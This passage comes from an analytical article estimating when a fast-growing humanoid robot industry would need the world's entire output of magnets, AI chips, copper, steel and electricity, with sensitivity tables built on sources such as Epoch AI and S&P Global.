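| Neodymium magnet with little or no heavy rare earth | NdPr | 30–45 | Tolerates less heat |
| Ferrite magnet | None | 3–5 | Heavier, larger motors |
| Aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnet | Little or none | 5–9 | Bulky, easier to demagnetise, contains cobalt |
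| Iron nitride magnet | None | 35–40 in theory | Breaks down with heat, unproven at scale |
| Motor without permanent magnets | None | Not applicable | Uses power even to hold a joint still |

Alden estimates that a ferrite motor has to be only about 30% heavier than a neodymium one to give the same torque. Ferrite has a tenth of neodymium's energy product, but energy product rises with the square of a magnet's field, so ferrite's field is about a third as strong. A designer can make up some of that loss with more magnet and more copper. In a 60-kilogram humanoid with 15 kilograms of motors, ferrite would add 4.5 kilograms, plus a little more because the hip and shoulder motors would have to move the extra weight. A warehouse robot could carry that. Fingers have no room for larger motors, but if ferrite replaced three-quarters of the neodymium magnet mass in other joints, the date when robots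 need all the world's NdPr would come two years later.

The IEA is more cautious about ferrite, which it describes as inefficient in compact motors and weak at high temperatures. Iron nitride would solve more of the problem if it worked at scale. Niron Magnetics has begun building a factory in Minnesota to make it, but the material can lose nitrogen when hot, which is a serious fault in a motor.

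Some electric cars already use motors without permanent magnets. These motors suit robots less well because they need a constant current to produce their magnetic field. A car's motor rarely has to hold still under load, but a robot's shoulder motor does whenever the arm holds something up, and the current drains the battery and heats the joint. If carmakers switched to magnet-free motors, robot makers could buy the magnets that cars now use, which contain almost a third of the heavy rare-earth supply. Copper mostly replaces the magnets in these motors, and Adamas Intelligence warns that they would increase copper demand.

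## When would robots need all the world's advanced chips?

In the reference case, humanoid makers would need the world's whole output of AI chips after about 11 years, around 2036. That falls between the first gear shortage and the magnet shortage, but it is much less certain than those two dates because nobody knows how much computing a robot needs to do a person's job. With plausible values for that, the date could be anywhere from 4 to 17 years after 2025. Output of AI computing has also been growing faster than robot production does in the reference case, and while that continues, robots' demand for chips can't catch up with supply.

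A robot depends on three sets of chips. Ordinary chips control its motors and read its sensors. A processor in its body handles balance and camera images. Chips in a data center can run the larger AI model that decides what the robot should do.

### Chips inside the robot

The ordinary chips are the least worrying. Each motor needs a controller that switches the current in its coils thousands of times a second, and the chips for this come from older factories that also supply cars and washing machines. Denain and Rivière give motion controllers a fairly low ceiling of 3.75 million humanoids a year, but a controller is a finished circuit board, so making more mainly takes assembly lines. The supply of tiny silicon motion sensors would last much longer. If a robot used 100 of them, a year's output of 31 billion would be enough for 310 million robots, which the reference case reaches after 14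 years. Denain and Rivière mention chips as a possible limit on drones, but drone makers already build a thousand times as many machines as humanoid makers.

Many humanoids carry a computer from Nvidia's Jetson line, and Tesla designs its own chips for Optimus. This estimate generously assumes that every robot carries a processor as large as those in AI data centers. Chipmakers cut processors from 12-inch silicon wafers, and Epoch AI expects dozens of usable processors of that size from each wafer. At 30 per wafer, a million robots would take about 33,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates from the revenue of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that the world made about 3.8 million wafers in 2025 on the most advanced processes (labeled 3 to 5 nanometres), so a million robots would use less than 1% of them. All of those wafers would supply about 115 million robots a year, a level that robot production would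 reach in 12.8 years. Halving the processor's size would delay that by about a year.

The on-board computer also needs memory, say 100 gigabytes. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), an expensive kind that sits beside the processors in AI data centers, gives a minimum for world output. The HBM market was worth about $35 billion in 2025. At $10 to $20 a gigabyte, Epoch AI's range, that is roughly 2.3 billion gigabytes, enough for 23 million robots a year. Robots would use ordinary memory, though, and manufacturers make far more of that. SK Hynix, one of the main HBM suppliers, earned only 40% of its memory revenue from HBM in late 2024, and HBM costs more per gigabyte than ordinary memory. World memory output is therefore probably at least 2.5 times the HBM figure, which puts the crossing date at 11.8 years or later.

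### One robot's share of a data center

Binder first estimates the computing power needed to replace one worker. A 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith suggests that one petaFLOP/s, or a million billion calculations a second, is probably enough to match a human brain. An employee works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so replacing one takes an average of 0.23 petaFLOP/s. Binder rates a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual AI chips) at 30 petaFLOP/s, enough to replace about 130 workers. A robot that works around the clock does the work of about four people, so it needs 4/130 of a server, or about a quarter of a GPU.

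That share should probably be twice as large. Binder's server comes to 3.75 petaFLOP/s per GPU, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists 1.98 for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The difference is probably because Nvidia's advertised figure assumes that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. At 1.98 petaFLOP/s per chip, a robot that needs one petaFLOP/s uses about half an H100.

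Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts all AI chips into H100 equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit calculations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3. Its sales figures add up to 9.7 million H100 equivalents for the first three quarters of 2025. Fourth-quarter figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million, which brings the year's total to roughly 14 million.

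The total agrees with an estimate based on cumulative AI chip sales, which Epoch AI puts at 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If sales grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year, the latest year accounts for 60 to 70% of these, or 12 to 14 million. Epoch AI's margin of error for most individual chips is about 1.5-fold in either direction, and a supply error of that size would move the date by only about seven months.

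At half an H100 per robot, 14 million H100 equivalents would supply about 28 million robots a year. That is roughly 1,750 times the number of humanoids built in 2025, and production would reach it in 10.8 years. With Binder's figure of a quarter of a GPU per robot, it would take 11.8 years.

Robots will use very little of the chip supply for most of that time. The 16,000 humanoids of 2025 would have needed 0.06% of that year's AI chips, and a million humanoids would need under 4%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About 8 million robots would need that much computing, and makers in the reference case would build that many by the end of 2033.

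Most of this computing is likely to stay outside the robot because it uses so much power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so half of one at full power would empty a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in under six hours even if the robot never moved. A data center can also switch its chips to other work while a robot is charging or waiting.

### How much computing does a robot need?

Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power runs from 0.01 to 100 petaFLOP/s. That factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so if the robot industry doubles every year, the two ends give dates more than 13 years apart.

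| Computing per robot (petaFLOP/s) | H100 equivalents per robot | Robot ceiling (a year) | Crossing date (years after 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 2.8 billion | 17.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 280 million | 14.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 million | 10.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.8 million | 7.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 280,000 | 4.1 |

At the low end, robots would run short of magnets about five years before they ran short of AI chips. At the high end, they would run short of chips about a year before they ran short of planetary gears. No other input has a range this wide, because the magnet mass per robot is uncertain by a factor of about two.

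The brain is also an indirect guide to robots. Carlsmith asked how much computing would match everything a brain does, but stacking boxes uses only some of the brain's abilities. Binder therefore treats one petaFLOP/s as a loose upper bound on what good software would need, and notes that AI already does many narrow tasks with less computing than a brain. But nobody has yet built a robot that can do most manual jobs, and the first software that can may use more computing than necessary.

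Current robot models offer a rough comparison with Binder's figure. Many of those released in 2025 have a few billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. A model does about two calculations per parameter for each token it reads, and a token is a small patch of an image or a piece of a word. A model with 3 billion parameters that reads 600 tokens of camera images ten times a second would therefore need 36 trillion calculations a second. Chips usually reach only part of their rated speed. If the robot's chip reaches a quarter, it must be rated at 0.14 petaFLOP/s. That is a seventh of Binder's figure, and at that level robots would need all the world's advanced chips after 13.6 years.

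Such a model can't do most manual work, though. If a robot used a model 100 times as large for every decision, it would need 14 petaFLOP/s, and the time until robots need all the world's advanced chips would fall to about 7 years. Some developers avoid this by having a small model issue movement commands many times a second while a large one plans less often. With the large model running once a second, the two together need about 1.6 petaFLOP/s, close to Binder's figure. The large model's size and how often it runs are guesses, so this result suggests that Binder's figure is reasonable but doesn't confirm it.

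Rated calculations per second are also an incomplete measure of a chip, because running a large model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory and exchange data with neighbouring chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculations grew only 2.6-fold. If robots need the same kind of computing as those agents, the supply that matters to them is growing faster than the H100 count shows. Software is also becoming more efficient, which would delay the date further.

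### Competing with other buyers

If robot makers could get only a tenth of the world's AI chips, they would run short after 7.5 years instead of 10.8. If they could get only a hundredth, they would run short after 4.1 years, the same as if they could get all the chips but each robot needed a hundred times as much computing.

At first, robot makers could probably get only a small share of the world's advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, and the memory shortage since then suggests that little would be available to a new buyer. They also used over 90% of advanced packaging capacity, the factory lines that join processors and memory into a single unit. According to Epoch AI, wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023.

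However, robot makers could pay a lot for chips. Binder puts the cost of an eight-GPU server at $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and network. At half a GPU per robot, that comes to about $27,000 per robot, nearly as much as the $30,000 he assumes for the robot's body. A robot that does $260,000 worth of work a year could still pay for itself if chips cost several times as much.

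Other AI businesses could pay more for chips than robot makers could. In Binder's model, a chip replaces the same number of workers whether it runs office software or robots, but robots also need bodies. If AI could do both kinds of work, investors would therefore earn more per chip by automating offices first. Replacing the roughly 160 million workers in the United States, at 0.23 petaFLOP/s each, would take about 18 million H100 equivalents, somewhat more than the world produced in 2025. Replacing a billion workers elsewhere would take another 115 million, or eight years of output at the 2025 rate. Demand for chips to automate office work may therefore make it hard for robot makers to buy them, long before robots need a large share of the world's output.

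### How fast chip supply is growing

Fixed output is a worse assumption for AI chips than for magnets. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's new generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers.

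If advanced chip sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will be about 35 million H100 equivalents. If output stayed fixed at that level instead of the 2025 level, a robot sector that doubles every year would need all of it in 12.1 years rather than 10.8. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the sector would never need the whole output, because supply would grow faster than demand.

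It is unlikely to continue at that rate for a decade. The table compares AI chip output with the inputs chipmakers need, using Epoch AI's figures for the inputs.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold (H100 equivalents) | 5.3 million | 14 million | 2.7 |
| Leading-edge wafers (3–5 nm) | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.5 |
| Packaging capacity at year end (wafers a month) | about 37,500 | about 70,000 | 1.9 |
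| HBM sales | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9 |

AI computing grew faster than any of its inputs partly because each new generation does more calculations per chip. For example, Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI.

AI companies also took a larger share of the available wafers, which they can keep doing for a while. The four big designers used only about 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, and most of the rest went into products such as phones and computers. If all leading-edge wafers went to AI chips, output could rise about eightfold without a new wafer factory. That would raise the ceiling to about 230 million robots a year and delay the crossing date by three years, to 13.8 years. But packaging and HBM would also have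 to expand eightfold, and no leading-edge wafers would be left for new phone processors.

After that, growth would depend on better chips and new factories. Leading-edge wafer output was 30% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Analysts expect packaging capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 43% more than a year before. The next table shows when robots would need all the AI chips produced if supply grew at each of these rates.

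| Growth of AI-chip output | Robots double every 6 months | Every year | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 10.8 | 32 |
| 30% a year | 6.6 | 17 | never |
| 43% a year | 7.3 | 22 | never |
| 2.5-fold a year | 16 | never | never |

(Years after 2025, with half an H100 per robot.)

Supply growth delays the date when robots need all the world's advanced chips much more than it delays the date for magnets. If robots double every year and chip output grows 43% a year, demand gains on supply by only about half a doubling a year, so the wait is about twice as long as it would be if chip output stayed flat.

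### Are leading-edge chips the real limit?

In Binder's growth model, an automated economy doubles about every year, and commenters on his post disagree about whether chipmaking could keep up. One had long expected leading-edge chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital, because chip production might be very hard to double every year with current technology. That commenter now thinks chips are unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth but considers the question open, particularly whether much higher spending can make up for the long lead times of such a complicated industry.

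Binder replied that chipmaking is a small part of the capital that an automated economy needs, even with pessimistic costs, and that investors can compensate for long lead times by building more capacity at once. For example, if a chip factory takes three years to build and output must double every year, the industry will need eight times its present capacity in three years, so factories with seven times today's capacity must already be under construction. That is expensive, but the economy could afford several times as many chip factories if they make up only a few per cent of all capital.

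This argument applies to an economy that is already growing at that pace. Today's chipmakers don't have seven times their present capacity under construction, and if a boom began tomorrow, extra money could not finish a three-year project in one year. Binder models the path from the present economy separately, and he doubts that chips would be the bottleneck there either. But he had not studied chips in detail and acknowledged that a shortage could be hidden inside one of his model's larger sectors. Gear shortages are hidden in the model in the same way.

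The commenter suggested that chips might hold back the fourth doubling instead of the first, and the wafer figures make this plausible. AI chip output could double about three times by taking wafers from phones and other products. At one doubling a year, that would take three years, about as long as the first new factories would take to build in this example. Those factories would be ready in time only if investors ordered them at the start, before anyone saw a shortage.

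Another commenter asked whether the difficulty applies only to leading-edge chips. Factories make these with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print very small features. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines. Makers of chips with larger features don't need them, so they could probably expand more easily.

AI companies could fall back on older chipmaking processes. Nvidia's older A100 is made on a 7-nanometre process that doesn't need EUV, and Epoch AI rates it at just under a third of an H100. If AI companies had to replace each H100-class chip they would otherwise buy with one A100, robots would run short of chips only about 1.7 years sooner. Huawei already relies on similar processes, and its chips made up about 4% of the world's AI computing sold in 2025.

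The chip industry's record partly supports both sides. Demand for AI chips has exceeded supply since 2023, and buyers had plenty of money. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing rose from $39 billion in its 2024 fiscal year to $102 billion in the next, according to Epoch AI. Packaging and HBM were the inputs that limited AI chip production, and the supply of both nearly doubled in 2025, after packaging capacity grew by a factor of about 2.6 in 2024. This supports Binder's view that spending can overcome a bottleneck. The slower growth expected for packaging in 2026 supports the commenter. Leading-edge wafers haven't been tested in the same way, because AI used so few of them that chipmakers had little reason to double wafer output.

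The next few years should provide that test. As AI takes a larger share of leading-edge wafers, chipmakers will have to add factories instead of moving wafers from one customer to another. If wafer output then doubles in a year or so, chips probably won't limit robot growth before gears and magnets do. If output keeps growing 30% a year while prices climb, the commenter's worry is justified. Binder could also give chipmaking its own sector in his model of the transition, and he expects that change to be easy.

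The dispute depends mostly on how much computing a capable robot uses. Binder assumes that AI will need about as much as a human brain. He agrees that a requirement a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expects falling costs to shorten the slowdown. A developer could settle much of the dispute by measuring how much data-center computing a robot uses during a full warehouse shift. The chip industry has about a decade to prepare if each robot needs half an H100, but about four years if each needs 50, and a chip factory started today would take most of that time to build.

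Fast-growing computing also needs more electricity, and therefore more copper for generators, transformers and cables. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, according to Epoch AI, so half an H100 uses about 700 watts. With A100s, the computing would take about 1,300 watts. Binder assumes 1,000 watts for the robot itself.

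## When would the robot sector need all the world's copper?

In the reference case, it would take about 17.5 years, until the early 2040s, for the copper inside humanoid robots to equal everything the world mines. Gears, chips and magnets would run short earlier. But most of the copper a robot depends on is outside it, and counting the data centers, power stations and grids behind each robot brings the date forward to about 14 years, around 2039. If a sector doubled every year and used as much copper per dollar of capital (buildings, machines and infrastructure) as the rest of the economy, it would need all the world's copper when it held only 4 to 7% of the world's capital.

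### Copper inside the robot

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that a typical humanoid weighs about 60 kilograms and contains 4 to 8 kilograms of copper. The motors contain 2 to 3.5 kilograms, the wiring 1 to 2, the battery 0.5 to 1.5, and the sensors and chips 0.5 to 1. A battery-electric car contains about 72 kilograms, the same as nine humanoids with 8 kilograms each.

The world's mines produced 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to *Copper*, the US Geological Survey's yearly summary (Flanagan 2026). If each robot needs 8 kilograms, that would be enough for 2.9 billion robots a year, which the reference case reaches after 17.5 years. If each needs 4 kilograms, it takes one year longer. Adamas Intelligence points out that robots working around the clock may also need spare batteries. Two spare packs would add as much as 3 kilograms of copper per robot,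 which would shorten the 17.5 years to 17.0.

Refineries produced about 29 million tonnes, more than the mines did, because they also melt down scrap. Using the refinery figure would delay the date by only four months. Supply growth would make little difference too. Mine output grew 1% in 2025 and refined production grew 4.2%, according to JM Financial Services' *World Copper mine output up 1% in 2025, refined production gains 4.2%* (2026), which cites the International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body. If mine output kept growing 1% a year, the date would come three months later. At 4.2% a year it would come about a year later, but refineries can't outgrow the mines for long unless they find much more scrap.

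Counting four-legged robots would have a larger effect. If each contains a third as much copper as a humanoid, the date comes 1.4 years sooner, the same shift as for magnets.

Robot makers could easily pay for this copper. At the 2025 London price in Flanagan's summary, 8 kilograms cost about $80.

### Is the 16.5 million tonnes a yearly figure?

The S&P Global study also estimates that humanoids would need 0.4 million tonnes of copper in 2040 if 250 million are in use by then, 1.6 million tonnes if there are a billion, and 16.5 million tonnes if there are 10 billion. A February 2026 news article by S&P Global reports that 10 billion robots in operation "would require another 16.5 million mt of copper", which sounds like the total for all of them. That would be only 1.65 kilograms per robot, far below the study's own range per robot.

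The study's chart shows that these are yearly amounts. To have a billion robots in use by 2040, makers would build 205 million that year, using 1.6 million tonnes of copper at 8 kilograms each. To have 10 billion in use, they would build about 2.1 billion that year, using roughly 16.5 million tonnes. All 10 billion together would contain about 80 million tonnes. Adamas Intelligence calculated that 10 billion robots would take four times the world's yearly copper output, or about 9 kilograms each, which is close to the study's figure.

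The study's billion-robot scenario is close to the reference case, which reaches 205 million robots a year in 2039. At that point, humanoids would use 7% of today's copper mine output. The 10-billion-robot scenario would use 72%, which is half a doubling short of all of it.

Other buyers may need more copper by then. S&P Global expects world demand, excluding humanoids, to grow from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, 10 million more than supply. Mining companies including BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan supported the study, and they benefit if governments believe a shortage is coming. Still, the forecast suggests robot makers would be bidding in an already tight market.

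### Copper behind the robot

The copper needed outside a robot depends mostly on how much electricity the robot uses. Binder assumes its body uses about 1 kilowatt, and its half share of an H100 chip in a data center uses another 0.7. Binder's figure for the body is probably high, since Adamas Intelligence gives about half that for Tesla's Optimus during intensive work. The table uses S&P Global's figures for the copper in each kind of equipment.

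| Where the copper is | Copper needed per kilowatt (kg) | Kilowatts | Copper per robot (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | – | – | 8 |
| Data center | 36 | 0.7 | 25 |
| Fossil-fuel power station | 3.3 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Transmission and distribution grid | up to 34 | 1.7 | up to 57 |
| Total | | | up to 96 |

The grid figure is the least certain. S&P Global expects yearly electricity generation to rise from 32 to 38 million gigawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030, which is like adding about 137 gigawatts of constant supply each year. Grids would use about 4.6 million tonnes of copper a year over the same period, or 34 kilograms per kilowatt added. The 34 kilograms is an upper limit because utilities use some of this copper to replace old lines. Data centers also tend to connect directly to high-voltage lines, which are often aluminium.

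At 96 kilograms per robot, the world's mines could supply 240 million robots a year, and the robot sector would need all their copper in 13.9 years. If factories and data centers had power stations next door and needed no grid, that would take 15.2 years. Solar power would add about 19 kilograms of copper per robot, compared with 6 for fossil-fuel plants, based on S&P Global's figure of 2.2 kilograms per kilowatt and panels that average a fifth of their rated power. Batteries would add more.

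Copper demand therefore depends partly on how much computing a robot needs. If each robot needed ten times as much, or five H100s, its total copper use would rise to about 570 kilograms, and the robot sector would need all the world's copper after 11.3 years. It would need all the world's AI chips almost four years earlier.

### Machines that make machines

The table leaves out the factories that build the robots, the machine tools in those factories and the plants that make the machine tools. Total intensity includes all of these and every supplier further back in the chain.

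Suppose the robot sector consists of two industries, one that builds robots and one that builds machines, and that nothing wears out. A robot contains 8 kilograms of copper and a machine contains 40. Building one robot a year takes one machine, and building one machine a year takes half a machine.

If the sector doubles every year, its continuous growth rate is 0.693, so it needs 0.693 new machines for each robot it builds. The machine industry must expand to supply them, which takes another 0.24 machines. Building those takes another 0.08, and so on. The whole series adds up to 1.06 machines per robot. A formula gives the same result in one step. If x is the number of machines built per robot and g is the growth rate, then

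x = g × (1 + 0.5x), so x = g ÷ (1 − 0.5g)

| Doubling time | Machines built per robot | Copper in the robot (kg) | Copper in the machines (kg) | Total intensity (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 | 8 | 181 | 189 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| 3 years | 0.26 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Total intensity rises faster than the growth rate because machine makers keep a larger share of their output for themselves as growth speeds up. At a growth rate of 2, or a doubling every four months, they would keep all of it, leaving no new machines for the robot factories. That is the fastest the two industries could grow. Binder's Von Neumann rate is the same kind of limit for the whole economy.

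The total intensity of 50 kilograms is 6.3 times the direct figure, so if robot output doubles every year, the sector would need all the world's copper 2.7 years sooner. A real estimate would need the copper content of everything that hundreds of industries buy from each other. A simpler method starts from the copper already in the world's buildings and equipment.

### How much of the world's capital would use all the copper?

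Binder estimates that people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper in total, and that nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, infrastructure and equipment. If the robot sector has a share s of the world's capital and contains as much copper per dollar of capital as the world average, it holds about 800 × s million tonnes of copper.

If the sector doubles every year, it adds to this copper at a continuous rate of 0.693 a year. It therefore buys 0.693 × 800 × s, or about 555 × s, million tonnes a year. Setting that equal to mine output gives

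555 × s = 23, so s = 4.1%

The world's mines now add about 2.9% a year to the 800 million tonnes. A sector that grows 24 times as fast needs only a twenty-fourth of the capital to use the same amount of copper. In general,

share of capital = world output ÷ (growth rate × amount in use)

The sector's share of production could be larger than 4%, because factories that run day and night make more with the same equipment. This calculation depends only on how much equipment the sector has and how fast it adds more.

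### How much copper is still in use?

The 800 million tonnes is a good estimate of the copper mined so far. Flanagan reports that 600 million tonnes had been mined as of 2015, and ten more years at about the present rate bring the total to slightly over 800 million.

Binder's claim that nearly all of it is still in use is more doubtful. S&P Global puts the copper in use at over 450 million tonnes, based partly on data from the International Copper Association, the industry's trade body. It estimates that products containing 8.4 million tonnes of copper reached the end of their life in 2025 and that recyclers recovered only about half of that copper. The rest mostly went to landfill or stayed in abandoned equipment. At that rate, over 4 million tonnes are lost each year, so S&P Global's lower figure is more plausible.

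*Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, calculates that a third of the 27 million tonnes of copper used in 2023, or 9 million tonnes, came from recycling. That is about twice S&P Global's figure for copper recovered from old products. The larger figure probably includes factory offcuts, which return to the furnace within months and don't add to the supply for new users.

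The table gives the share of capital at which the robot sector would need all the copper mined each year, for both estimates of the copper in use. The last two columns give how long it would take to reach that share if the sector starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's capital.

| Doubling time | Share, 800 million tonnes in use | Share, 450 million tonnes in use | Years to reach it, 800 million | Years to reach it, 450 million |
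|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.1% | 3.7% | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 1 year | 4.1% | 7.4% | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| 3 years | 12% | 22% | 31 | 33 |

### From a share to a date

One ten-thousandth is a convenient starting share, but today's humanoid industry is much smaller. With 800 million tonnes of copper in use, a sector with that share would hold 80,000 tonnes and, if it doubled yearly, buy about 55,000 tonnes a year. At 96 kilograms per robot, that is enough for about 580,000 robots a year, a rate the reference case reaches 5.2 years after 2025. Adding the table's 8.7 years gives 13.9 years after 2025. This matches the earlier date because both calculations assume 96 kilograms per robot.

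Using S&P Global's estimate of 450 million tonnes of copper in use gives the same date. A ten-thousandth of the world's capital would then hold less copper, so the sector would reach that size sooner but take correspondingly longer to grow from there to needing the world's whole copper output. The estimate affects the sector's share of capital at that point but not the date, as long as the calculation starts from a known number of robots and a known amount of copper per robot.

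A sector that began by taking over existing factories would start much larger. If it doubled every year, it would need all the world's copper after 5.4 years starting with a thousandth of the world's capital, or after 2.0 years starting with a hundredth, using the 800 million tonnes figure. It wouldn't have to buy the copper already in those factories, but it would need new copper for every doubling after that. The first doubling from a hundredth would take about 8 million tonnes, more than a third of what the world's mines produce in a year. So if investors converted a large part of today's industry within a few years, copper could run short much earlier than in the reference case.

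### Would the robot sector use more copper than average?

The copper in each $1,000 of new equipment allows a rough comparison. World GDP is about $110 trillion and about a quarter of it goes to investment, so the world invests about $28 trillion a year. It also uses about 28 million tonnes of copper a year, or about 1 kilogram per $1,000 invested. The true average for investment is a little lower, because some of that copper goes into cars and household appliances, which don't count as investment when households buy them.

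| Equipment | Basis | Copper per $1,000 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 8 kg, $30,000 | 0.3 |
| AI data center | about 430 kg and $425,000 per eight-GPU server | 1.0 |
| Electricity grid | about 84 million tonnes, $7.5 trillion, 2025–2040 | 11 |
| World average | 28 million tonnes, $28 trillion a year | about 1 |

Robots use little copper per dollar of equipment, data centers use about the average amount, and grids use more than ten times the average. The date therefore depends mostly on how many new power lines the sector needs. Counting its full share of the grid, each robot requires 96 kilograms of copper and roughly $65,000 of equipment, or about 1.5 kilograms per $1,000. Without the grid, the total is about 0.65 kilograms per $1,000.

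Factories could raise or lower the figure. Machine tools, motors and transformers contain a lot of copper, but Binder expects the fastest-growing economy to use mostly steel. About half of the world's copper now goes into buildings, vehicles, air conditioners and household appliances, and the robot sector would need few homes or family cars. Binder considers copper the most important metal constraint, but he expects it to slow growth only modestly, even with falling ore grades and no switch to aluminium.

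The sector would therefore probably use between two-thirds and one and a half times the average amount of copper per dollar of capital. At the high end, it would need all the world's copper once it held 2.8% of the world's capital instead of 4.1%, which would happen seven months sooner. At the low end, it would need all the copper once it held 6.2%, seven months later than at 4.1%.

### Steel, aluminium and electricity

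For steel, the robot industry's total need matters much more than the amount in each robot, because buildings, machines and power stations contain far more steel than robots do. Binder puts iron ore production at about 2.5 billion tonnes a year, which contains about 1.5 billion tonnes of iron if the ore is 60% iron. That would be enough for 25 billion 60-kilogram robots a year, even if they were made entirely of steel. Robots alone would need all of that iron after 20.6 years, three years later than they would need all the copper.

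In the share-of-capital formula, the date depends on how many years of present output are now in use. For copper, that is 35 years by Binder's figure and 20 by S&P Global's. Steel and aluminium output have each more than doubled since 2000, growing faster than copper's, so less of what is in use was made decades ago. If 15 to 20 years of present output is in use, a sector that doubled yearly would need all the steel or aluminium output when it held about 7 to 10% of the world's capital. If the sector started with one ten-thousandth of that capital, this would happen only about a year after it needed all the copper on Binder's figure, or at about the same time on S&P Global's. A sector that used twice as much steel per dollar as the average would run short of it a year sooner, perhaps before copper. Steelmakers have plenty of ore but would need more furnaces. Aluminium makers would mainly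 need more electricity, because smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours.

Electricity works differently because customers use it as soon as power stations generate it. A sector with 4% of the world's capital and average electricity use per dollar of capital would take 4% of the world's electricity, whether it doubled every six months or every three years. Starting from one ten-thousandth of the world's capital, it would need 13.3 doublings to use all the electricity now generated. If it used four times the average because its plants ran day and night and burned little fuel, it would still need 11.3 doublings. Calculating directly from the number of robots gives a similarly late date. Today's power stations could run about 2.1 billion robots at once if each used 1.7 kilowatts. If owners scrap 10% of their robots each year, the reference case would have that many in use after about 16.7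 years, when makers would be building about 1.7 billion a year.

New power stations, however, would run short much sooner. S&P Global expects the industry to add the equivalent of over 650 one-gigawatt reactors a year until 2040, on top of the 11,000 or so gigawatts already installed. A robot sector that doubled yearly and used the average amount of power per unit of capital would need all of those additions when it held 8.5% of the world's capital, about a year after it needed all the copper by Binder's figure. If it used twice the average, it would need them at 4.3%, at almost the same time as the copper. This fits Binder's finding that power supply takes longer to double than any other part of the economy. Solar panels might ease the shortage at first, because factories can already make about twice as many panels as buyers order, by S&P Global's estimate.

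## How much does the date change when the assumptions change?

If robot production doubles every year, most other assumptions change the date when robots need the world's whole output of each input by one to four years. Changing the doubling time moves most of these dates by far more. The date for chips is the exception, because nobody knows how much computing a robot needs or how long chip output will keep growing at its recent pace. If growth speeds up as robots get cheaper, all four inputs could run short within about two years of each other.

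### The four inputs side by side

Each row starts from the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 and holds world output at its latest yearly figure. The last three columns give the number of years until robot makers need all of that output. NdPr is the neodymium and praseodymium in magnets, and an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip.

| Input | Use per robot | Robot ceiling (a year) | Supply ratio | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 3 years |
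|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 6 and 4 | 500,000 | 31 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15 |
| AI chips | half an H100 | 28 million | 1,750 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 32 |
| NdPr | 0.92 kg | 95 million | 5,900 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 38 |
| Copper, with data centers and power supply | 96 kg | 240 million | 15,000 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 42 |
| Copper in the robot only | 8 kg | 2.9 billion | 180,000 | 8.7 | 17.5 | 52 |

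The ratio for copper with its power supply is about 480 times the reducer ratio, a difference of nine doublings. The copper shortage would therefore come 27 years after the reducer shortage if production doubled every three years, but only four and a half years after it if production doubled every six months. The copper dates leave out the machines in robot factories, which matter more when growth is fast, so with six-month doubling the copper shortage would probably come a little earlier than estimated.

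### One assumption at a time

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their reference values. Each cell gives the earliest and latest crossing dates, in years after 2025.

| Assumption | Reducers | AI chips | NdPr | Copper (96 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, 6 months to 3 years | 2.5–15 | 5.4–32 | 6.3–38 | 6.9–42 |
| Doubling time, 6 to 16 months | 2.5–6.6 | 5.4–14.4 | 6.3–16.7 | 6.9–18.5 |
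| Input per robot | 3.4–5.0 | 4.1–17.4 | 12.0–13.2 | 11.3–15.2 |
| Supply growth | 5.0–8.3 | 10.8–22 | 12.5–15.3 | 13.8–14.7 |
| Available share, 10% to 100% | 1.6–5.0 | 7.5–10.8 | 9.2–12.5 | 10.6–13.9 |
| Starting size | 2.8–6.2 | 9.3–12.0 | 11.1–13.7 | 12.4–15.1 |

The shorter range for the doubling time runs from the recent pace of humanoid production to the slower of the two market forecasts for 2030. It is the fairer comparison because humanoid makers have already grown faster than a doubling every three years.

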